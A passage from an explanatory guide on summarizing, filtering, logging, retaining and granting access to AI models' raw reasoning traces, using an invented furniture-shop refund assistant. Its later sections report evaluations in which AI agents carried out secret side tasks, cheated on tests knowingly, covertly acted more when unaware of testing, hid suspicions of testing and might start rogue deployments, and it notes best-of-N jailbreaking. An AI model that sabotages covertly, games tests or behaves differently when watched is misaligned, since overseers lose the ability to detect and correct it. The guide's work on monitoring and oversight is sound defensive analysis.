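2. Make the checklist from the raw text alone. A reviewer lists the facts that must survive and the facts that must not appear before reading the summary. Someone who has already read a smooth summary will find it easier to overlook what is missing.
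3. Have two people compare each pair independently. Park and colleagues used three labels for faults in reasoning that also suit summaries: omission, contradiction and invention. The deployer should add a fourth, for leaks.
4. Measure whether the reviewers agree. Park and colleagues had a model screen their error-free examples before two people checked them. The two people's agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the deployer's reviewers agree much less, the checklist is probably too vague.
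5. Count lost facts and leaked facts separately. A summary that reads "Working on your request" leaks nothing and loses everything, so an average of the two scores would flatter it.

If two reviewers each spend five minutes on every pair, 400 pairs take about 67 hours of reviewer time. If 30 of the 300 randomly selected summaries omit an essential fact, the estimated omission rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

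The checklists for two products might begin like this.

| Product | Must survive | Must not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture shop | The offer is 10% of $240. The reason for the offer is the damage policy. | The address, the suspicion, the 25% ceiling |
| Coding agent | Unconfirmed assumptions, failed tests, altered tests, files deleted | Passwords, the deployer's instructions |

Some facts are needed to explain a decision but are also ones the deployer may want to withhold. If the model had offered Whitlock less because of her earlier claims, the shop might not want her to read that, but a summary that mentioned only the damage policy would mislead her about the reason. The shop should then show no summary and have a person review the decision, because removing the sentence about her claims and showing the rest would be worse than showing nothing.

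If the summarizer is a reasoning model, its trace can help explain a fault in the summary, but good intentions in the trace are not a reason to pass the summary. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that summarize documents containing a planted claim. Its labels for the models' reasoning include one for cases where a model reasons toward a faithful summary but produces an unfaithful one. It also notes that two models can produce identical unfaithful summaries in entirely different ways. Reviewers should therefore judge the summary first, then use the trace to decide how to repair the summarizer's instructions.

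### How many leaks a good filter misses

Suppose the furniture chain produces 50,000 traces a day and 2% of them contain material to withhold. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains material to withhold | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 490 | 48,510 | 49,000 |
| Total | 1,440 | 48,560 | 50,000 |

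Fifty leaks a day amounts to more than 18,000 a year, even though the filter sounds excellent. About a third of the traces it blocks are harmless, because harmless traces are so common that wrongly blocking just 1% of them produces many false alarms. The best filter for personal data in Ahrend and colleagues' comparison caught 85%, which would let 150 leaks through each day.

This calculation assumes users see every trace in full. If a summarizer leaves out the sensitive material for 90% of the traces that contain it, only 100 summaries a day contain any, and a filter that checks the summaries misses 5 of them. It blocks 499 harmless summaries, almost the same number as before. In practice the filter may miss more than 5, because sensitive material that remains in a summary has often been reworded.

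The chain can also make the filter stricter. If a stricter setting caught 99% of the original 1,000 and wrongly blocked 5% of the rest, it would let 10 through and block 2,450 harmless traces. That is a good trade for a furniture chain, because a customer whose summary is blocked still gets the answer. It may not be for a coding agent, because a strict filter is likely to block legitimate security work as a suspected attack, which would hide the summary from the people who most need to follow what the agent is doing.

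### Telling users what they are reading

Users should be able to see that the text is a summary, that another model wrote it and that it is incomplete. The following wording would do.

| Situation | Label |
|---|---|
| Summary | "Summary of the assistant's reasoning, written by a second AI model. It leaves out details and may not show the real reason for the answer." |
| Summary on a small screen | "AI-written summary, not the full reasoning" |
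| Empty or blocked summary | "No summary is available for this answer." |
| Progress update | "Status update from the assistant" |

The warning about the real reason is necessary because even a perfect summary repeats the faults of the raw reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Headings such as "How I decided" or "Full thought process" therefore overstate what the summary shows.

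Using one message for both empty and blocked summaries is less candid than the notice Anthropic showed in early 2025, when it encrypted part of Claude's reasoning. But a third of the chain's blocks would be mistakes, so "withheld for safety reasons" would cast suspicion on hundreds of innocent customers a day. Attackers could also use that message to learn which requests had triggered the filter. A coding agent's users have a better claim to know about a block because they rely on the summary to supervise the work. That product could say "We withheld this summary".

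A label can correct a false belief about what the text is, but Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment suggests that it may not make people more careful. The label should still stay with the summary in saved chats, exports and shared links, where the next reader may not know that a second model wrote it.

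## What to log and how long to keep it

A deployer that runs an open-weight model has to hold the raw reasoning between tool calls, but can choose whether to keep it afterwards. Old reasoning may explain a mistake discovered later, but it can also leak for as long as the deployer has it.

### What each log is good for

A log is a record that software writes automatically as it runs. The table shows five kinds of log that the furniture shop could keep about Dana Whitlock's refund.

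| Log | What it would hold | Best use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Time, model version, about 100 reasoning tokens, normal finish | Finding when a fault began | All content |
| Actions | The order lookup and its result, the $24 offer | Establishing what the assistant did | Why it did so |
| Conversation | Her messages and the answers | Settling what the shop promised | Anything the answers left out |
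| Summary | "Looking up the order and the damage policy" | Finding the right conversation quickly | Possibly the deciding reason |
| Raw reasoning | "Two damage claims already this year. Is she trying it on?" | Finding out where the model went wrong | Causes that the model never wrote down |

Debugging usually requires raw reasoning, but only from a few recent failures. Older traces are less useful if the deployer has since changed its model or instructions.

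A customer may complain months after the event, and investigators can't control when that happens. They first need a record of the model's actions, then the conversation. Raw reasoning can suggest an explanation that is in neither, such as a misread order record.

A monitor that reads each trace as the model writes it needs no log, but some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slight rewordings of a request until the model complies with one. People could probe the shop's refund ceiling in the same way. That pattern would be visible in their messages, though, so it is a better reason to keep conversations than to keep reasoning.

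The actions and the conversation are the strongest evidence of what happened. A trace shows what the model wrote, which may not be what produced the answer. The shop should also record which version of its developer instructions was in use, since nobody can judge a 10% offer without knowing the rule at the time.

### Four policies compared

Suppose Whitlock complains four months later that the shop offered her less because of her surname.

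| Policy | Effect on privacy | What the shop has after four months |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | No log can leak | A $24 refund in its accounts |
| Keep summaries and actions | Less personal data, though lookup results may repeat her order record | What the assistant looked up and offered, for her and for other customers |
| Also keep raw text for 30 days | One month of traces can leak | The same, unless someone saved her trace in time |
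| Also keep raw text for two years | Two years of traces can leak | Everything, including the suspicion about her claims |

Keeping nothing means deleting everything when the conversation ends, which the shop has to define, perhaps as 24 hours without a message. Some models, such as DeepSeek's, need their earlier reasoning sent back whenever a request includes tools, so a customer who returns after the deletion would have to start a new conversation. The policy still allows live monitoring, but an alert is hard to investigate if the shop has deleted the text that triggered it.

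Summaries and actions are good evidence for this complaint. The shop can compare the offers it made to customers with similar damage and different surnames. It can also rerun Whitlock's case many times, changing only the name, and see whether the offers change. Her trace might settle the matter if it mentioned her surname, but a trace that didn't mention it would prove little. The rerun only shows how the model behaves now, and the provider may have retired the version she dealt with.

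Keeping raw reasoning traces for a short time helps most with faults that people notice quickly. A deployer can choose the period by looking at how long past complaints took to arrive. Suppose 90 of a furniture chain's last 100 complaints arrived within 30 days and 98 within 180 days. If the chain kept traces for 180 days instead of 30, it would store six times as many traces and have them for eight more complaints in every 100.

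Keeping reasoning traces for a long time is hard to justify for a refund assistant. It makes more sense for something like a hospital's clinical assistant, where a single decision can do serious harm that may take years to appear. Even then, the hospital could keep only the traces behind high-stakes recommendations. A small random sample is enough to measure how the model's reasoning changes over time, but it will rarely include the trace behind a particular complaint.

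The best choice for the furniture chain is to keep raw text for 30 days and a record of actions for longer. Staff should be able to save an individual trace before its deletion date.

### Storage is cheap

The chain handles 50,000 conversations a day. If each uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and a token takes up about four bytes, the storage needed is:

- 50,000 × 3,000 = 150 million tokens a day
- 150 million × 4 bytes = 600 million bytes, or 0.6 GB a day
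- 0.6 GB × 180 days = 108 GB in six months

At an illustrative price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, storing 108 GB costs about $2.50 a month. The chain therefore has almost no financial reason to delete anything, and a product team that never sets a deletion date may not notice the extra charge.

The exposure is much larger, because those 108 GB hold the reasoning from 9 million conversations and would fit on a memory stick. If 2% of traces contain material the chain wants to withhold, as in the earlier filter example, a thief who copied the store would get 180,000 sensitive traces. With 30-day retention, the store would hold 1.5 million traces, 30,000 of them sensitive.

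### One conversation, two records

In this invented example, the chain can limit the damage further by storing the reasoning apart from the conversation and giving each record its own key and deletion date.

| Field | Conversation record | Reasoning record |
|---|---|---|
| ID | C-48213 | R-90657 |
| Created | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Contents | Messages, order lookup, $24 offer | Raw reasoning |
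| Versions | The model and the developer instructions | None |
| Link | R-90657 | None |
| Purpose | Refund disputes | Finding faults and investigating incidents |
| Encryption key | The conversation store's key | A key used for this record alone |
| Delete on | 1 December 2028 | 31 December 2026 |
| Deletion rule | Delete on the date, or earlier after a valid erasure request | Destroy the key and the text on the date, or whenever C-48213 goes |
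| Hold | None | None |

The link runs only from the conversation to the reasoning, so staff who handle a deletion request can use Whitlock's conversation to find the model's reasoning, but someone who steals only the reasoning store can't look her up by account. The thief would also need the keys, which the chain should keep in a separate system.

Encrypting each trace with its own key makes deletion more dependable. Backups are awkward to edit, so a trace deleted from the main store may survive in a backup for months. Once the deployer destroys the trace's key, nobody can read any encrypted copy. This works only if backups of the keys expire quickly. Searching is also slower, because software has to decrypt each trace before reading it.

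The "hold" field suspends deletion. If Whitlock complains on 20 December, staff can enter a reason and a review date to keep her trace past the 31st while the others expire on schedule. A court order may require a much wider hold. When a trace expires, the chain should keep a one-line note of its ID, the date and the rule applied, so it can show the deletion was routine.

These dates mean little if other copies, such as those in error reports and tracing tools, have no deletion date. Anthropic's *API and data retention* notes that once a deployer exports monitoring data to an outside service, that service's retention rules apply. The chain should either keep raw reasoning out of such exports or require the service to delete it within the same 30 days.

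### What a deployer can log when reasoning is hidden

A deployer that rents a closed model can log everything in the earlier table except the raw text. It can also record whether a summary was missing, whether the provider redacted a block and how many tokens the model used for reasoning. A sudden drop in reasoning tokens after an update might help explain a rise in bad answers.

A deployer can also store the encrypted reasoning blocks, but they make a poor archive. The deployer can't read them, and a block may work only with certain models. OpenAI says reasoning from GPT-5.6 models does not carry over to the GPT-5.5 family. Anthropic says only Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read blocks from either model. Once a provider retires the models that can read a block, the deployer has no ordinary way to use it.

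Encrypted blocks can also hold personal data, and they may not stay unreadable, given Panfilov and colleagues' work on extracting hidden reasoning. The shop should delete them when the conversation closes. For later investigations, it would do better to save the inputs, the tool results and the exact model version so it can rerun the case.

### What the provider keeps meanwhile

Deleting the deployer's copy of the reasoning does not delete the provider's copy. Providers keep some customer data to detect abuse and some to continue conversations. Under "zero data retention", which usually requires approval, they agree, with some exceptions, not to store prompts and responses after answering a request.

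The table gives the terms as of late 2026. They come from the data documentation of OpenAI, Google and Google Cloud, and from two Anthropic pages, *API and data retention* and *Covered Models*. Covered Models are Anthropic's most capable models, and it requires extra safeguards for them. They currently include versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

| Service | Normal retention | Zero retention | Is reasoning covered? |
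|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; stored responses for at least 30 | For approved customers | Yes, under zero retention |
| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days | By agreement | Yes, thinking is an eligible feature |
| Claude API, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Temporary, for some customers | The rule covers "prompts and model completions" |
| Gemini API | 55 days for abuse monitoring | If the customer takes specific steps | The list covers prompts, context and output |
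| Claude Fable and Mythos on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | May not be possible | The rule covers prompts and responses |

The terms are clearest about reasoning when nothing is stored. For its zero-retention customers, OpenAI decrypts a reasoning block in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it without writing it to disk. When OpenAI stores the conversation, it keeps the reasoning too.

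The last three rows don't mention reasoning, so they may or may not cover it. Anthropic bills thinking as output, and a misuse log would naturally contain text that helps detect misuse. A deployer should assume that these logs include the reasoning unless its contract rules that out.

Turning off storage in OpenAI's interface stops OpenAI from saving the response for later use, but OpenAI still keeps abuse logs, so this is not zero retention. If the shop uses OpenAI's separate Conversations feature, the content stays until the shop deletes it.

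For models other than Covered Models, Anthropic's developer documentation states that the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, but *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a limit of 30 days for deleting inputs and outputs. It is safer for deployers to plan for 30 days of retention.

Zero retention has exceptions that a deployer should know about before promising anything to its customers:

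- Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years.
- OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice.
- Some features need storage. Claude's batch processing, for example, keeps data for 29 days.

Coding agents can have much longer defaults. Anthropic can make transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines available to the employer through its Compliance API. Transcripts made available this way are kept for six years unless the employer sets a different period or has zero retention for those sessions.

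Google also offers logs for the deployer's own use, separate from its abuse logs. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, the deployer's logs are on by default for its Interactions interface, and for ordinary content requests in projects created since 26 October 2026. A developer who starts a new project may therefore be keeping a log without choosing to, and should check the setting.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic are moving some of this storage to their customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. It is due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Its software looks for patterns across related requests,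 and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

Neither system removes the need for stored data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's software must unlock the text to scan it, even if its employees can't read it. It also reports that Anthropic will still require 30 days of retention, but on the customer's servers. A deployer that joins either scheme gains control over the data but has another store of customer conversations to secure and delete on time.

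### The EU AI Act's six-month rule

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. These include AI used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. A furniture shop's tool for ranking job applicants would be high-risk, but its refund assistant normally would not.

Three articles set out the duties:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
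- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same with the logs under its own control.

Both retention rules require keeping logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can override that minimum.

The Act defines "provider" differently, as the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the furniture chain builds its own hiring tool on a rented model, the chain may be both the tool's provider and its deployer, with both sets of duties.

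These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Article 26 therefore doesn't yet legally require deployers to keep their logs.

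### Do "logs" include reasoning?

The Act doesn't define "logs" separately, but Article 12 uses the word for the automatic recording of events. That fits an entry such as "the tool rejected applicant 4127 at 10:42" better than several pages of reasoning. The Act's one detailed list of required log contents, for remote biometric identification, supports this reading. It includes times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, but not the system's intermediate work.

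The purpose of the logs supports a broader reading. If a hiring model counts an applicant's age against her in its reasoning, the records should help people find that risk, and a bare list of events would not reveal it. A monitor's alert, saved as an event, could serve the purpose without the full text, but only if the monitor caught the problem.

Whether the chain must keep the traces also depends on how the company builds the system, because Article 26 covers logs that the system generates automatically and that are under the deployer's control. If the hiring tool writes every trace to a log file on the chain's servers, the chain will struggle to argue that the file is not a log. If the chain receives only encrypted blocks, the model's provider holds the readable text, and the chain has a much better argument that the text is outside its control.

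No court can settle whether "logs" includes reasoning text by applying the duties until those duties take effect. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the legal framework for monitoring models in use as less developed than the technology. Until there is official guidance, a company running a high-risk system with readable reasoning has good reason to plan to keep that reasoning for six months, encrypted and separate from the main log. It should record why it needs the text, because the Act will not justify keeping it if "logs" turns out to mean only events.

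### What the GDPR allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to reasoning that contains personal data. It covers ordinary products as well as high-risk ones, and it can apply to a shop outside the EU that sells to people in the EU. It sets no fixed retention period, but under Article 5 a company must collect personal data for specified purposes, limit it to what those purposes require, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

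"It might be useful one day" is too vague to meet that test. "Investigating faults reported within 30 days" is specific enough to justify a retention period, and the chain's complaint figures would help to defend it. The chain also needs a legal basis for keeping the text. The AI Act does not require logging for a refund assistant, so the chain would probably have to show that its interest in finding faults outweighs the effect on its customers. That would be harder to show if it kept every trace for a long time.

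Reasoning raises two problems that an order record usually doesn't. First, it may be inaccurate, and Article 5 also requires accuracy. "Is she trying it on?" is an unsupported suspicion about a named person, and the longer it is stored, the more chances someone has to act on it. Second, a model can infer things the customer never stated. If a customer asks whether a desk will fit a wheelchair, the model may write that she is disabled. The shop may then hold health data, which has stronger protection under Article 9, without having asked for it.

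Customers have a right to know how long the shop will keep their data, or how it decides. A privacy notice that mentions only chat messages would not tell them this about the reasoning. Customers can also ask for erasure under Article 17, but the shop may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or must keep it by law. Those exceptions can justify keeping Whitlock's trace during her dispute, but not keeping all other customers' traces.

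Anonymous data falls outside these limits, but deleting the text of traces on time is more reliable than trying to make it anonymous. The filters that Ahrend and colleagues tested missed too much to justify keeping filtered traces indefinitely. Even a trace with no names can identify someone through an address or an unusual order.

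## Who may read the raw reasoning

A short retention period reduces how much raw reasoning a deployer holds, but one careless reader can still expose what remains. The furniture chain has to decide which people and programs may open a trace, and how much of it each may see. The table covers nine kinds of reader. In the table, "business customers" are companies that buy the deployer's product, such as small shops that rent the chain's assistant.

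| Reader | What they need | What a summary or redacted copy would deny them | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor | Every trace, as the model writes it | Signs of misconduct that the summarizer left out | Alerts copy private text into a staff chat |
| On-call engineer | A few traces from failed conversations | The step where the model went wrong | Browsing, or pasting traces into tickets |
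| Safety or abuse reviewer | Flagged traces | The harmful passage they have to judge | Treating the model's guess about a customer as a fact |
| Support staff | What the assistant did, and under which rule | Nothing they need | Repeating the model's suspicions to the customer |
| Contractor | The sample it has to check | Context for labeling a trace correctly | Copies on another company's machines |
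| Business customer | Traces from its own users' conversations | The cause of a fault in its own instructions | Reading another client's data |
| Outside evaluator | Raw traces from its own tests | Evidence of whether a model knew it was cheating | Theft from the evaluator |
| Academic researcher | Many unedited traces | A way to check whether summaries are faithful | Publishing text that identifies someone |
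| Auditor | The record of who read what, and some traces | Whether a surname entered into a decision | Seeing only the cases the deployer picked |

Support staff can do their job without reading the model's raw reasoning. To answer Dana Whitlock's complaint, a support agent needs to know that the assistant looked up her order and applied the 10% rule. An agent who also read "Is she trying it on?" in the reasoning might treat her with suspicion, though the model's only evidence was two earlier claims.

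Abuse reviewers need to see the harmful passages that a content filter would remove. If a customer asks how to make a furniture fire look accidental, the reviewer has to see how far the reasoning went before the model refused. The deployer can redact the customer's name and address and leave the harmful passage intact.

Contractors and academic researchers often don't need traces from real customers. The chain can run the assistant on invented customers and share those traces unedited. These traces would still contain the 25% refund ceiling, so the recipients should sign a confidentiality agreement. A contractor that has to read real traces should do so inside the chain's system, with downloads turned off.

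### What a monitor loses with a summary

An automated monitor can read every trace so people don't have to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a system that reads the reasoning along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The deployer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one, or investigate further.

A monitor may miss much more if it can't read the raw reasoning. In an early experiment, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, gave AI agents an ordinary software task and a second task to carry out in secret. It set the monitors to flag 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the secret task, the monitors caught it 52% of the time on average if they couldn't read its reasoning and 80% of the time if they could.

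Reasoning made less difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. The summaries may have left out the useful parts, or they may have had little to add because the monitors caught Claude very often without them. The experiment was small, with six main tasks and nine secret ones.

At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI's models to monitor the runs that included GPT-5's raw reasoning. A deployer that sends its traces to another company's monitor gives that company a copy, so the deployer should check the terms first. An alert that quotes a trace creates another copy, which many people may be able to read in the alert channel. Alerts should instead contain the trace's ID and the type of problem.

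### Controls on human readers

METR (2026) describes how it protects other companies' unreleased models. Only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can generate or see its output. METR's software checks authorization on every request, and METR periodically reviews who has access. The chain could apply the same rule by job, so that an engineer on call for the refund assistant can request its traces but not the hiring tool's.

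Readers should see a redacted copy first. Software can replace names and addresses with placeholders but keep prices, dates and tool results, which engineers usually need. Filters miss some personal data, so the redacted copy is still confidential.

Each request should include a ticket reference and a reason, and should expire within hours. A second person should approve opening the full text. An approver may not be available at night, so an on-call engineer could open the text immediately and have a manager review the reason the next day.

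For every reading, the software should also record who opened which trace, when, why, and whether they saw the redacted or the full version. The record does little good if nobody looks at it. METR sends most of its logs to a system that searches for signs of unauthorized access, and it escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. The chain could check that each reading has a matching ticket, since an employee who opened an ex-partner's trace would probably not have one.

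Finally, the people who read traces should be separate from those who train or tune the model, because a model trained on readers' objections may learn to leave the objectionable parts out of its reasoning. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on its models' reasoning. Companies don't always avoid such pressure. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists Anthropic's exposure of reasoning to "grading pressure" among the topics of the company's August 2026 report.

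In a small shop, the same person may investigate faults and tune the model. The shop can still block its training software from reading the stored reasoning, and reward the model for issuing correct refunds rather than for reasoning that sounds agreeable.

### Investigating a wrong refund

Suppose Omar Reyes uses a $100 voucher to buy a $400 bookcase, which arrives with a cracked shelf. The damage policy entitles him to 10% of the full price, or $40, but the assistant refunds $30. He complains nine days later, while the chain still has the trace.

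1. A support agent opens the conversation and the record of actions. She sees that the refund is $10 short, pays Reyes the difference and opens a ticket. She has no access to the reasoning.
2. The on-call engineer checks the actions. The order tool returned the right price, but the assistant told the refund tool to pay $30. The mistake happened between those two steps, and only the reasoning covers that gap.
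3. He requests the trace for two hours, citing the ticket and giving the reason "Refund doesn't match the price in the order record". The software opens the redacted copy.
4. The copy reads: "[NAME], [ADDRESS]. Bookcase 400, voucher 100, so he paid 300. 10% = 30. Offer $30." The engineer now has a likely cause and no need for the full text.
5. The trace may not be faithful, so he tests the idea. Using an invented customer, he runs the case 20 times with the voucher and 20 times without. The refund is wrong in 17 of the runs with the voucher and in none of the others.
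6. He moves the calculation into the refund software, which always uses the full price. Then he searches the action records for other customers who used vouchers and received too little. He doesn't need their reasoning for this.
7. He explains the cause in the ticket in his own words, so that the support agent can tell Reyes what happened. If he pasted in the trace, support staff could read it, and it might stay there long after its deletion date.

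A summary such as "Checked the damage policy and worked out a 10% refund" would have been accurate, but it would not have helped the engineer, and neither would a redacted copy without the numbers.

If the assistant ran on a closed model, the engineer would have to skip steps 3 and 4 and guess what to vary. He might test the type of furniture and the kind of damage before he thought of the voucher. He would probably find the fault eventually, but other customers might lose money, as Reyes did, before then.

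### What outside evaluators could and could not conclude

Outside evaluators have used raw reasoning to judge whether models misbehave knowingly. METR (2025) searched reasoning for signs of cheating in its own tests and concluded that the models cheated despite knowing users wouldn't want it. The models' actions alone would have shown the cheating, but METR would have found it much harder to tell whether the models had misunderstood the task.

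In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the depth of access and breadth of analysis allowed it to reach a conclusion "without the caveats needed by previous projects".

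Access to raw reasoning did not remove all uncertainty from METR's (2026) June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate how long a software task takes people if the model can complete it half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR did not consider either figure robust.

METR also worried that future models might show fewer faults because they had learned to evade monitoring. It said evaluators could not rule this out in an ordinary test before release, since they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

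Some experiments require evaluators to edit the reasoning as well as read it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran one with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 suspected it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An evaluator who saw only o3's actions might have thought it better behaved than it would be in ordinary use.

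Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls raw reasoning part of the minimum that evaluators need. It also asks for access to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview supports the request for activations. The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 0.8% of cases. In 6.5%, its activations suggested that it suspected a test but didn't write this down. Apollo evaluates models for AI companies, so it has an interest in wider access, but an evaluator who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of the cases in which the model seemed to suspect a test.

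The UK's AI Security Institute says that reading a model's reasoning might reveal cheating, and that people can usually, but not always, understand the reasoning. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, models in the institute's tests often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning. In some runs, though, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it. The institute has since released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

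### Who controls what evaluators publish

An evaluator with access to raw reasoning may not be free to publish what it finds. METR's terms have varied widely, even within 2026. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It took on that review before Anthropic announced wider access, and it expects different terms in future. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

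| METR's 2026 assessment | What METR had | What the company could keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' internal agents, May | Raw reasoning and non-public information | Its own non-public information; it could also withdraw silently |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Raw reasoning, through OpenAI's interface | Conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information |
| Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal report only | Any part of the review, or all of it |
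| AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | Non-public evidence from the company | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred |

Companies don't always use these powers. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and METR didn't change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's review. Sato said the redactions to the 2025 public report on GPT-5 included some longer extracts of reasoning, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

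According to METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but can't check much of the evidence behind them.

A deployer that hires an outside tester should agree on the terms before the test starts. At a minimum, the terms should let the tester disclose that the deployer removed something and whether it mattered to the conclusions.

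Evaluators also need good security. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) mentions secure enclaves (isolated computing environments) and confidentiality agreements as possible safeguards.

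### The argument over wider disclosure

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes different levels of disclosure for different readers. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators could audit the decisions of high-risk systems. The post argues that researchers need more access to find out whether reasoning predicts bad behavior.

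Hiding raw reasoning can limit outside research, including OpenAI's. When OpenAI compared the monitorability of its models with that of other companies' models, it used three whose full reasoning it could access: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. It did not include Anthropic's newer models, whose full reasoning is hidden.

Providers have reasons to refuse access to raw reasoning. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. OpenAI also wanted to keep its models' reasoning uncensored for monitoring. These are good arguments against publishing raw reasoning, but much weaker ones against letting a few researchers read it in an isolated environment under a confidentiality agreement.

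For now, the provider decides who may read the raw reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes access to reasoning as "gray-box", meaning a partial view of how a system works, and notes that outside access is still at the developer's discretion. Researchers can only request access, though courts and regulators may be able to demand more.

Confidential access also leaves the public relying on the evaluator's judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards that way. OpenAI has released test data and code from its monitorability research, so outsiders can repeat the tests on models whose reasoning they can read, but they can't check OpenAI's results against the raw reasoning of its hosted models.

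### Paying for reasoning that the customer cannot read

A business that uses a closed model pays for reasoning tokens it never sees. In OpenAI's sample record of a request, the customer could see only 14% of the output tokens it paid for.

At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the furniture chain's 150 million reasoning tokens a day would cost $1,500 on a closed model, or about $550,000 a year. An overcount of 10% would add about $55,000 a year, and the chain could not detect it from the answers.

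The chain can check parts of the bill:

- It can add up the token counts for each request and compare the total with the invoice. This catches billing mistakes but not wrong counts.
- It can time the responses. If the model writes its answers at 100 tokens a second and pauses for 10 seconds beforehand, 1,000 reasoning tokens are plausible and 5,000 need explaining. Speeds vary, so this catches only large errors.
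- It can run the same test conversations every week. A sudden rise in reasoning tokens with no improvement in the answers is worth raising with the provider, though a model update could also cause it.

None of these checks verifies the exact charge. The length of a summary doesn't help, because a short summary can cover a long trace. The size of an encrypted block is only a rough clue, since the provider controls its format and can add padding.

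The customer also has to trust that it is getting the model it pays for. The obstacles for evaluators listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* include providers that switch to weaker models without notice when demand is high. Ansari treats lying about which model is running as a separate threat, and finds that current methods of overseeing AI services work only if the company serving the model cooperates.

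A deployer running an open-weight model on its own machines could count every token itself. A large customer of a closed model could negotiate for an independent auditor to work on the provider's premises and count the tokens in a random sample of the customer's requests. The auditor would report only the totals, so the provider could keep the reasoning secret. If the customer had zero data retention, it would first have to let the provider store that sample.

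## Monitoring the system through its reasoning

The furniture chain's automated monitor has to find the few conversations in which the assistant did something wrong. Sometimes it can do this from the refund record alone. For example, a $90 refund on a $240 desk exceeds the 25% ceiling. But if the assistant offers a customer $20 when the policy entitles her to $24, the record looks the same whether the model made an arithmetic error or reduced the offer because of her earlier claims.

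OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It expects monitors to catch many severe kinds of misconduct from actions alone, because highly destructive actions are themselves incriminating. Subtle misconduct is harder to catch because deliberately poor work can look exactly like an honest failure, though the model's reasoning may show which it was.

### How much the reasoning adds

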